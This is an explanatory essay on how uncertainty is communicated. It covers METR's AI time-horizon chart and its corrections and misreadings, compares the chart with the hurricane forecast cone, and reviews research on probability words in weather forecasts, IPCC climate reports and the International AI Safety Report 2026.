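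The interval is this wide because it accounts for chance in the choice of tasks. Testers who only repeat the same tasks can report much narrower error bars, which cover only chance variation between runs. When METR tried Opus 4.5 on one set of tasks with two testing systems, it got 289 and 270 minutes, only 7% apart. Readers need to know which of these sources of chance each benchmark's error bars include before comparing them.

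Even METR's wide interval rests on the assumptions that the human times are correct, that success follows a logistic curve, and that the right tasks are similar to those already in the suite. Resampling the same software tasks can't show how well a model would do other kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such work would be between three and seven minutes, far below the bottom of its published interval.

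### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number expected to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 moved to 5 hours 20 minutes. The additional long tasks helped to narrow its interval, and the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

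The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models themselves hadn't changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised chart measures a slightly different thing.

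On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty in the calculation had favoured small values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, whose halfway point lies near the long end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% further to the right. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In a note later that month for METR, the researcher Barry explained the mistake and tested how far other reasonable choices would move the results:

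| What Barry changed | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Only the private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowance for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher |
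| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Less affected |

Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was the longest at the time and closest to the upper end of the task suite. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on just the private tasks, which METR has never published. Barry suspects that the model is very good at a handful of the published tasks. Training on those tasks could also explain the gap, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them.

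Barry also recalculated the model's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed a few. This change lowered the estimate from twelve hours to nine, because even a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the published interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Each of Barry's changes on its own generally leaves the estimate inside that range. When Barry used only private tasks and also allowed for errors in the human times, the estimates were close to the bottom of the range, between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes depending on the curve. Barry warns against relying on these adjusted figures because nobody knows the true size of the errors. Still, they suggest that several defensible choices together can move the estimate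 as far as the distance between the published central estimate and the bottom of its interval.

Other adjustments raise time horizons. METR ignores people who gave up or ran out of time, although many of them would have needed longer than those who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

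On 8 May METR added to its chart an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite." The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, who works at METR, of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, that model had solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, testers have few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

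### How METR reports the strongest models now

Mythos Preview was the last point METR added to the original version of the chart. METR's page listed well-known models that had no published time horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR publishes a figure only when it is confident in it, so a missing point is not a sign that progress has slowed.

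METR returned to the chart on 20 November with a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is more than twice the old 16-hour limit, so the result depends on the added tasks, whose human times METR had to estimate.

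Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also covers work that calls for judgement, which a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Readers can learn more about the limits of a week-long horizon from these results than from a wider error bar.

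To study whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR now also investigates inside a company and reports its conclusions in prose. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR's and Anthropic's researchers had "significant uncertainty" about how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment gives readers better-informed judgements than the chart could, but far less opportunity to check them. The data behind the original chart are public, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to refit every curve in it.

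### How people misread the chart

In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji questioned the chart's basic premise that tasks that take longer are necessarily harder.

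According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people. A common misreading is that a model with a two-hour horizon can work by itself for two hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The Star reports that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, but METR gives three reasons why its chart doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs. The people it times come to each task with little background, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for an established employee. The tasks are mostly about software. And most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers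 judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, no model met the standard for an employee.

A manager can't use a model's horizon to decide what to delegate, either. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. By that standard, GPT-5's 50% success rate on tasks of about two hours would be of little use.

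People also make too much of small gaps between models. GPT-5 set a record in August 2025 with a time horizon of 137 minutes, ahead of 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. METR's intervals at the time ran from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and from 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4. Comparing the two still has some value despite the overlap, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last record.

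Journalists have also reported the doubling of task length as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Kwa notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate, since the failures that remain may take people longer to fix. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. For several models in the two-to-30-minute range, their better-fitting curves gave horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

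These examples come from news stories, social media posts and people who work on the chart. They are good evidence that the misreadings occur, but unlike the Florida survey about the cone, they can't show how common each misreading is.

### Critics and replies

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posted screenshots of the chart on X, with the message, often explicit, that AI might soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Marcus had earlier objected to the same generalization in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He accepted that METR made no claim about tasks in general, but none of the posts he saw mentioned that a result about software might not apply elsewhere.

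Kwa answered the chart's critics in his January note. He agreed that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He also acknowledged some puzzling results. For example, OpenAI found that on another set of paid software tasks, a model's success did not correlate with a task's price, which should roughly track the hours involved. But he stood by the long-run trend, arguing that errors in individual horizons hardly affect it.

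Simple arithmetic supports him. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the latest horizons by a factor of two, there would have been 12 doublings over the same period, and a seven-month doubling time would become about seven and a half months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied the human times in several ways and reached a similar result. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

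Claims that progress has recently accelerated are less secure, because they depend on fewer doublings and on the longest tasks. Most of those tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias, which would arise if METR had assigned its better workers to the harder tasks. The January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth through a change of tasks, which shows that the recent trend can change without any new models.

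Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are themselves estimates, which Naam derived from the models' scores on a broader index. The gap is also consistent with METR's view, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence against METR's measurement on software tasks, but strong evidence against using it to predict when AI will do research projects of a given length.

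### How far the chart resembles the cone

When Hurricane Charley approached Florida, many people focused on the forecast line and overlooked the danger to either side. METR's chart also has a prominent line, but it is the best-supported part of the chart, at least for the past, and the points for individual models are the least certain. People go wrong when they extend the line into future years. The error bar on each point reflects METR's uncertainty about that model, not about whether the pace of progress will last.

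METR's interval resembles the hurricane cone more strongly in what it omits. The cone leaves out storm surge and wind, and the interval leaves out errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people and differences between kinds of work. A manager who takes the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, as the worst case for office work in general makes the same mistake as a Naples resident who felt safe during Hurricane Ian because they were outside the cone.

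The containment reading can also mislead in the opposite direction, by leading a safety official to think that a model with a two-hour horizon poses no threat on day-long tasks. GPT-5's curve implies that it would pass about a quarter of those tasks, and an attacker may need only one success. Cotra notes that by March 2026 agents had built a web browser and a compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

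People share the chart, like the cone, without its explanations. METR's page answers a long list of common misunderstandings, but a screenshot of the chart doesn't include those answers. Faisal's headline said that AI could finish a week's worth of human work, without mentioning a success rate or software.

The two organisations set the width of the band differently. The National Hurricane Center sizes the cone from the errors of its past forecasts, and within days it can see where each storm went. METR calculates its interval by resampling tasks, and nobody will ever be able to observe a model's true horizon and compare it with the estimate. The January revision was a partial check, though an easy one to pass because the old and new suites share most of their tasks. METR listed old and new horizons side by side for seven models, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals.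 The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0.

The Center does not adjust the width of its cone to the individual storm, whereas METR calculates a separate interval for each model, so the chart can show that there is less evidence about one model than another. But METR's intervals have tended to grow as models improved, because fewer of the tasks were hard enough for the models to fail. Some readers might think a long error bar means the model is erratic, much as people think a wide cone means a large storm.

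A hurricane map also includes watches and warnings, but METR's chart comes with no advice. Some readers have concluded that a company should reorganise, and others that AI development should slow down. METR doesn't sell the models it measures, so it has less reason than a developer to exaggerate their abilities. But Kwa points out that developers train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, which makes it hard for METR to build gradable tasks that don't overstate what the models can do.

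### Changes that the cone research supports

The most promising change is to add a short table beside METR's chart listing a few real, recognisable tasks from its suite, with how long each takes a human and the model's success rate, much as the Embry-Riddle chart shows risks for named places. Readers would see that a model with a two-hour horizon can fail at 25-minute tasks and succeed at eight-hour ones. Nguyen and Fithian have already plotted each model's chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. They designed the plot to check the statistics and admit that its scale is unintuitive, so a public version would need plain percentages.

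METR could also put results from other kinds of work in the same image, such as a second set of points for operating a computer by sight or the results on judgement tasks, placed where a screenshot can't easily cut them off. These would be the equivalent of the coloured warning areas on the Center's 2026 map. The effect may be modest, since the new map did not strengthen people's intentions to protect themselves in the trial at Florida State University.

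METR should also put labels inside the image, starting with an axis title that includes "software tasks" and "50% success". The banner on Hurricane Ian's cone map did not prevent confusion, so METR should not rely on labels alone.

For models whose time horizons are too long for its task suite to measure, METR could print "more than 16 hours" instead of a point with an error bar. It should avoid marking the unreliable region with only dots or a paler shade, because most of the surveyed Floridians misread the dotted part of the old hurricane forecast cone.

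METR could show how uncertain the trend is by drawing many trend lines, each fitted to a different resampling of the tasks. Padilla and colleagues recommend such displays for overall patterns but not for single points. The lines would therefore suit readers who want to know how fast horizons are growing, but could mislead those who want to know about a particular model.

Researchers could test these designs by showing different groups either the current chart or a revised one, then asking each person which of several jobs they would give the model without checking its work. The jobs could include some well within the model's time horizon and some unrelated to software. Comprehension questions alone would not show whether any of the designs helps.

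## Probability words and numbers in weather and climate forecasts

A table of success rates beside METR's chart would help only readers who understand percentages. Weather forecasters have relied on the public to understand them since 1965, when American news media began giving the chance of rain as a number. Forecasters also use words such as "likely" and "possible", and climate scientists have agreed on fixed meanings for some of these words. Experiments show that words are easier to misunderstand than numbers, but numbers also confuse people when nobody explains what they refer to.

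### A 30% chance of rain

In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). They could answer that it will rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these.

About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the right answer, that a 30% chance of rain means it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. In each European city only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. Europeans also tended to pick the correct answer as the worst of the three, and one Milanese called it "most absurd". Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

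People who think the percentage refers to time or area believe that rain is certain and are unsure only when or where it will fall. This misunderstanding made little difference to whether they would carry an umbrella. For an hour's errand, people who chose the share of days as the meaning would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose area. The mistake could matter more to a farmer who hears "20%", thinks rain is certain and postpones the harvest.

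Dutch forecasters had published rain percentages since 1975, but most people in Amsterdam still chose the wrong answer when asked what they meant. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasters and the media, who rarely explained the number and sometimes explained it wrongly. For example, the Dutch weather institute's website equated a 30–70% chance with rain "in some places".

Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that the survey question was partly responsible for the wrong answers. They asked 92 Americans to rate several possible meanings of the forecast, and the correct one, "30% of the days like tomorrow", was rated the hardest to understand. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. People tend to trust sentences that are easy to read, so survey respondents may have rejected the correct answer because it was awkwardly worded.

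Juanchich and Sirota then worded the correct answer more smoothly and tested it on 114 other Americans. In the new version, rain would fall according to 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". An ensemble is a set of computer simulations that start from slightly different conditions. This time 59% chose correctly. Excluding people who wrote their own answer, 67% did, compared with 53% in an earlier online study that used the old wording.

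The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a pilot test, 29% of people thought the new sentence referred to a number of forecasters. The main survey did not list that misreading as a separate option, so people who held it could have picked the correct answer by accident. All the participants were also American, and two-thirds of New Yorkers had already chosen correctly in 2002, even with the awkward wording. A second question better supports the optimistic view, because 73% of participants recognised that it might not rain at all.

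Forecasters themselves do not all define the event in the same way. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, Allan Murphy and colleagues counted the chance of rain at a particular point, such as someone's house, as correct. Most participants instead chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which is always at least as high. Juanchich and Sirota report that forecasters mainly count the simulations in which rain falls anywhere in the area, but that the US National Weather Service also weights the result by area. The calculation is then

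chance of rain at a point = chance that rain forms × share of the area it would cover

A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance of forming, and expects it to cover 60% of the area if it does, would publish a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who is certain that showers will cover 30% of the area would also publish 30%, and in that case people who read the number as the share of the area that will get rain are right.

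Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence to forecasts that names the reference class. For a 30% chance of rain, it would explain that rain follows three out of ten such forecasts, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many patients thought this meant problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Patients seemed more at ease once he instead said that three to five of every ten patients have such problems. This is one doctor's experience, and Juanchich and Sirota note that experiments with clearer formats and explanations of rain forecasts have brought slight improvements at best.

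### The climate panel's words

When a forecast uses a word instead of a percentage, readers have to guess the number as well as what it refers to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by giving each term a fixed range. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 has this scale:

| Term | Probability |
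|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Some of the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This differs from ordinary conversation, where someone who says only "likely" usually implies that "very likely" would be too strong.

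The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. A Canadian climate report adopted both scales, and changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* describes the boundaries between levels as "fuzzy".

Separate scales for likelihood and confidence let authors distinguish chance from lack of knowledge, which the "Equal Chances" label on US seasonal maps does not do. But readers have to remember that "likely" and "high confidence" mean different things, although both sound like "fairly sure".

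### How people read the scale

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested the scale on 223 people at the University of Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences, most of them quoted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the report's writers meant, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

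The researchers divided them into four groups. One group received no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The other two saw a numeric translation beside the word in every sentence, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". One of these groups saw the IPCC's full ranges and the other saw narrower ones. The median best estimates were:

| Term | IPCC's meaning | No number in the sentence | Number in the sentence |
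|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no number, participants gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, and Budescu and colleagues doubt that the IPCC's authors meant anything so low. The differences between participants were not related to age, sex or general attitudes to climate change. People use the words differently, and most don't notice because they assume that everyone shares their meaning. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication".

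The separate table hardly helped. Of the people who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the IPCC's. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. But half the people who saw these numbers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

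Some of the sentences were confusingly worded. Budescu and colleagues had reversed four of the IPCC's statements to get enough examples of each term, producing sentences such as one in which it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives could easily give a high number. However, two of the three "very unlikely" sentences were originals, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term. The result for plain "unlikely" is less secure because all three of its sentences were reversed.

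Careless answers would also push the averages towards the middle, because someone guessing at a term that means 0–10% has far more room to guess too high than too low. But guesses would not have improved when the numbers appeared, so at least some people had misunderstood the words.

A much larger study in 2014 confirmed the pattern, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the separate table or with a numerical range beside each term. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Printing the range beside each term doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

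The numbers also brought readers' interpretations closer together across languages. This matters to an international body because probability words, unlike numbers, have to be translated and can change meaning in the process. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more.

Readers interpret probability words as closer to 50% than intended, so they underestimate the probability of nearly certain outcomes and overestimate that of rare ones. This can make well-established findings in climate reports sound doubtful. In medicine, overestimation tends to be the problem, since many side effects are rare. *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, by Craig, Taylor and colleagues, covers 17 earlier reviews of research on risk communication, most of them about health. One of these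 reviews, of 33 studies, found that patients took probability words to mean higher probabilities than experts had assigned to them. Craig and colleagues conclude that words work less well than numbers and that a combination may be best.

### Changing the scale

The IPCC could also change the ranges to fit the way people already talk. In the same international survey, participants gave the numbers they meant by the four terms in daily life. Ho, Budescu and colleagues used answers like these to build new scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017). They point out that many organisations, including some in intelligence work, have lists of probability words, but few have tested them.

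The researchers used the American answers to set new boundaries for the climate terms, then checked them against British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences. Budescu reports that about 40% of readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. The two sets of ranges differed mainly because ordinary speakers use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for much wider ranges than the IPCC does.

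Most interpretations fell outside the intended range even with the new scale, so the scale would not remove the need for numbers. If "very likely" began well below 90%, scientists would also need another term to distinguish the findings it now describes from merely probable ones, and readers would have to learn that "very likely" had a different meaning in new reports than in old ones.

Budescu recommends new ranges that do not overlap, with the numbers always beside the word. Authors could narrow a range when the evidence allows, writing "likely (65–75%)" even if "likely" normally meant 60–85%. The Illinois experiment supports this, because people who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower estimates. For "very likely", the typical gap between their lowest and highest values fell from 23 percentage points to 11.

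Giving a range addresses one of the best arguments for using words instead of numbers. Experts often disagree or have too little data to defend a single figure, and a precise percentage can make their knowledge look firmer than it is. A range shows that the probability is uncertain and, unlike a word, by how much. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood ranges better when they had both a lower and an upper bound, and understood uncertain findings better when they learned why the findings were uncertain. Only seven of the studies used nationally representative samples, and most of the 89 took place in Europe or the United States.

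Giving a numerical probability does not make a vaguely described event any clearer. One IPCC sentence gives the chance of "a large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, and two readers could agree on the probability but disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. Budescu and colleagues found some evidence that vagueness also affects how people interpret the probability word. Participants assigned higher probabilities to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the only reason.

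### How context changes a word

People can read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a research review for the UK Met Office, Mylne (2023) gives the example of a "slight chance". Someone who takes this to mean 1–5% for rain showers will probably take it to mean about 10–15% for a hurricane.

Readers can misunderstand a probability word if the forecaster chose it by comparing a risk with its usual level. Mylne observes that most people would call a 10% chance of a shower low but might call a 10% chance of a hurricane very high, because the chance of a hurricane on an ordinary day is probably far below 0.1%. If a forecaster writes "high chance" for that reason, a reader who doesn't know the usual level may think the hurricane will probably come.

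A phrase can also direct attention towards an event or away from it. "There is a small probability of flooding" makes people think about a flood, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about why it may not happen. Mylne reports that positive phrases can lead people to overestimate the chance, and negative ones to underestimate it. People are also likely to judge a forecast of a 70% chance of sun to be more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain, even when the two mean the same thing.

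The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested this choice in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025). Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described with a negative term than with a positive one such as "a small probability". Readers who see "unlikely" may therefore think scientists disagree when they actually agree that the chance is small. This is a reason to reconsider an earlier recommendation by Budescu and colleagues to build every term on the word "likely", since such a scale has to use "unlikely" for its lower half.

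"Possible" fits any probability above zero. When people see the word on its own, they typically take it to mean about 50%. But when psychologists show people a spread of outcomes and ask them to complete a sentence about what is possible, participants often choose the highest outcome, which may have a chance of only 5–10%. A speaker can therefore use "possible" to describe a rare extreme while the listener takes it to mean an even chance. With "unlikely", people choose outcomes beyond any in the data, although readers usually take the word to mean 10–40%.

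"Can" invites the same misunderstanding. Suppose storms of a certain type bring 20 to 80 millimetres of rain, but rarely as much as 80. A forecaster who says the next storm "can bring 80 millimetres" is correct but hasn't said how rare that is. Mylne advises printing the probability in such cases, so that "severe thunderstorms are possible" becomes "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)".

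People also interpret a forecast in light of earlier ones, so the same level of risk can cause more concern when it has just risen than when it has just fallen.

### Better decisions with probabilities

Most weather forecasts, apart from the chance of rain, still give a single value. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn points out that a forecast high of 53 degrees is the middle of a range, perhaps 49 to 56. A few degrees probably don't matter to anyone on a mild afternoon, but a fruit grower who sees a forecast low of 34°F, just above freezing, can't tell whether frost is very unlikely or almost as likely as not.

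A simple calculation shows why the probability matters. If protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, then over many similar occasions it pays to act whenever the probability *p* satisfies

p > C / L

Suppose that calling in an off-duty fire crew costs €2,000 and facing a storm without it costs €5,000. The fire service should call the crew when the chance of a storm is above 40%. Another service that would lose only €2,500 without the crew should wait until the chance is above 80%. At 60%, only the first should call its crew, so no single yes-or-no warning can suit both. The word "likely" doesn't help unless both services attach the same number to it.

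Emergency managers differ in how likely a storm must be before they start preparing. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes a German survey about a hypothetical storm. About 30% of managers would start preparing at a probability of 50%, and about 35% at 70%. In its early notices of severe weather at the time, the German weather service described storms as "likely" or wrote that they "may" occur, so each manager had to guess whether the probability had reached their threshold.

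The broadest evidence on whether people can use such numbers comes from *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022), a systematic review intended to be updated as new research appeared. Ripberger and colleagues looked for studies of how probability information affects people's decisions, intentions and behaviour when they need to protect themselves. They found 327 through electronic searches, earlier reviews and citation chains, and assessed them for quality and relevance. An online tool lets forecasters see how well the research supports each conclusion.

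Ripberger and colleagues conclude that average people can understand probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that this information generally improves decisions. Mylne, who summarises their review in detail, counts 15 references supporting the finding that probabilities do better than single-value forecasts. Seven support putting a number beside every probability word, and three support avoiding vague terms such as "possible". These counts do not measure the quality of the references, but they suggest that more research supports giving probabilities than supports the advice on particular words.

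Using both words and numbers also serves more readers. People who are less comfortable with numbers tend to rely on the story around a forecast and their existing beliefs about such events, while more numerate people focus on the percentage. Researchers have not settled whether "30%" is better than "3 in 10". The evidence is stronger for icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with the affected share highlighted. They are common in medicine but rare in weather forecasts.

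Forecasters sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Mylne reports that in nearly all the studies comparing probabilities with single-value forecasts, people who saw probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better. This does not mean that every study found an increase in trust. Fundel and colleagues cite experiments by Joslyn and her colleague Jared LeClerc as evidence that probabilities can make decisions easier and increase trust. If it rains, someone who was told there was a 30% chance of rain has less reason to feel misled than someone who was told it would stay dry.

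That benefit depends on good calibration, which forecasters can establish only for events that happen often enough. The German weather service judged its probabilities reliable for weather that occurs on about one to ten days a year at a given place. Its checks did not give stable results for rarer events. Forecasters may give a 5% chance of a once-in-20-years storm as their best estimate, but they have too few past cases to show that such storms follow 5% of those forecasts.

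## Likelihood words in AI safety reports

The IPCC defined "likely" so that the word would mean the same thing in every chapter of its reports. Experts on AI risk write for many of the same governments, but mostly without defining their likelihood terms. Officials read these experts' judgements in an international report on AI safety and in developers' published statements about their own models. Both contain phrases such as "plausible", "very low" and "cannot rule out", so readers have to guess the probability.

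### Phrases in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Neither its introduction nor its glossary sets out a scale for likelihood or confidence. The glossary defines more than 100 terms, including "risk" as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but not the words the report uses for probability.

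The table below lists seven phrases from the report. The last column shows what a reader could reasonably infer from each, judging by existing scales and research on similar words.

| Phrase | What it refers to | Probability a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "will likely automate" | AI taking over a wide range of cognitive tasks | 55–75% on the UK government's scale, 66–100% on the IPCC's |
| "will likely fail to prevent" | Safeguards letting through some AI-related incidents | The same ranges, or nearly 100%, since such incidents already happen |
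| "may increase" | The use of AI to manipulate people | Anything above 0%, perhaps about 50% |
| "it is plausible" | AI progress slowing, continuing or accelerating by 2030 | A few per cent to more than half, for each outcome |
| "remains uncertain" | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in cybersecurity | 50% each, or no estimate at all |
| "could not exclude the possibility" | New models helping novices develop biological weapons | Anything above 0% |
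| "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | Loss of control over AI, in the view of some experts | Less than one in 1,000 to better than even |

The report uses "likely" both for a disputed forecast about work and for something practically certain. The last phrase is about priorities as much as probability. Some experts think losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, and even a one-in-1,000 chance of that would merit attention.

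Readers can't judge how likely a risk is by how much space it gets, either. According to the chapter on risks, including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe.

The same vagueness appears in two shorter updates published in October and November 2025, between the first and second full reports. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote in the foreword to the first update that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. In the second, Bengio wrote that it is "often uncertain" how well current measures prevent harm. A minister could take this to mean the measures work about half the time, or that nobody has measured them.

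News coverage can quote a vague phrase without the more definite findings around it. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened with the finding that AI's overall trajectory remains "deeply uncertain". In the safety report's conclusion, that phrase appears near more definite statements, including that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially.

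### Disagreement and scenarios

When experts disagree, the report describes the main positions and often explains why people hold them. Some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it could happen and could be catastrophic. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will behave and where people will use them. Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether it will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

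These explanations help policymakers see what to watch. However, "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. Two experts who both put the chance of losing control at 2% might also be in different groups if one calls 2% implausible and the other thinks it merits attention.

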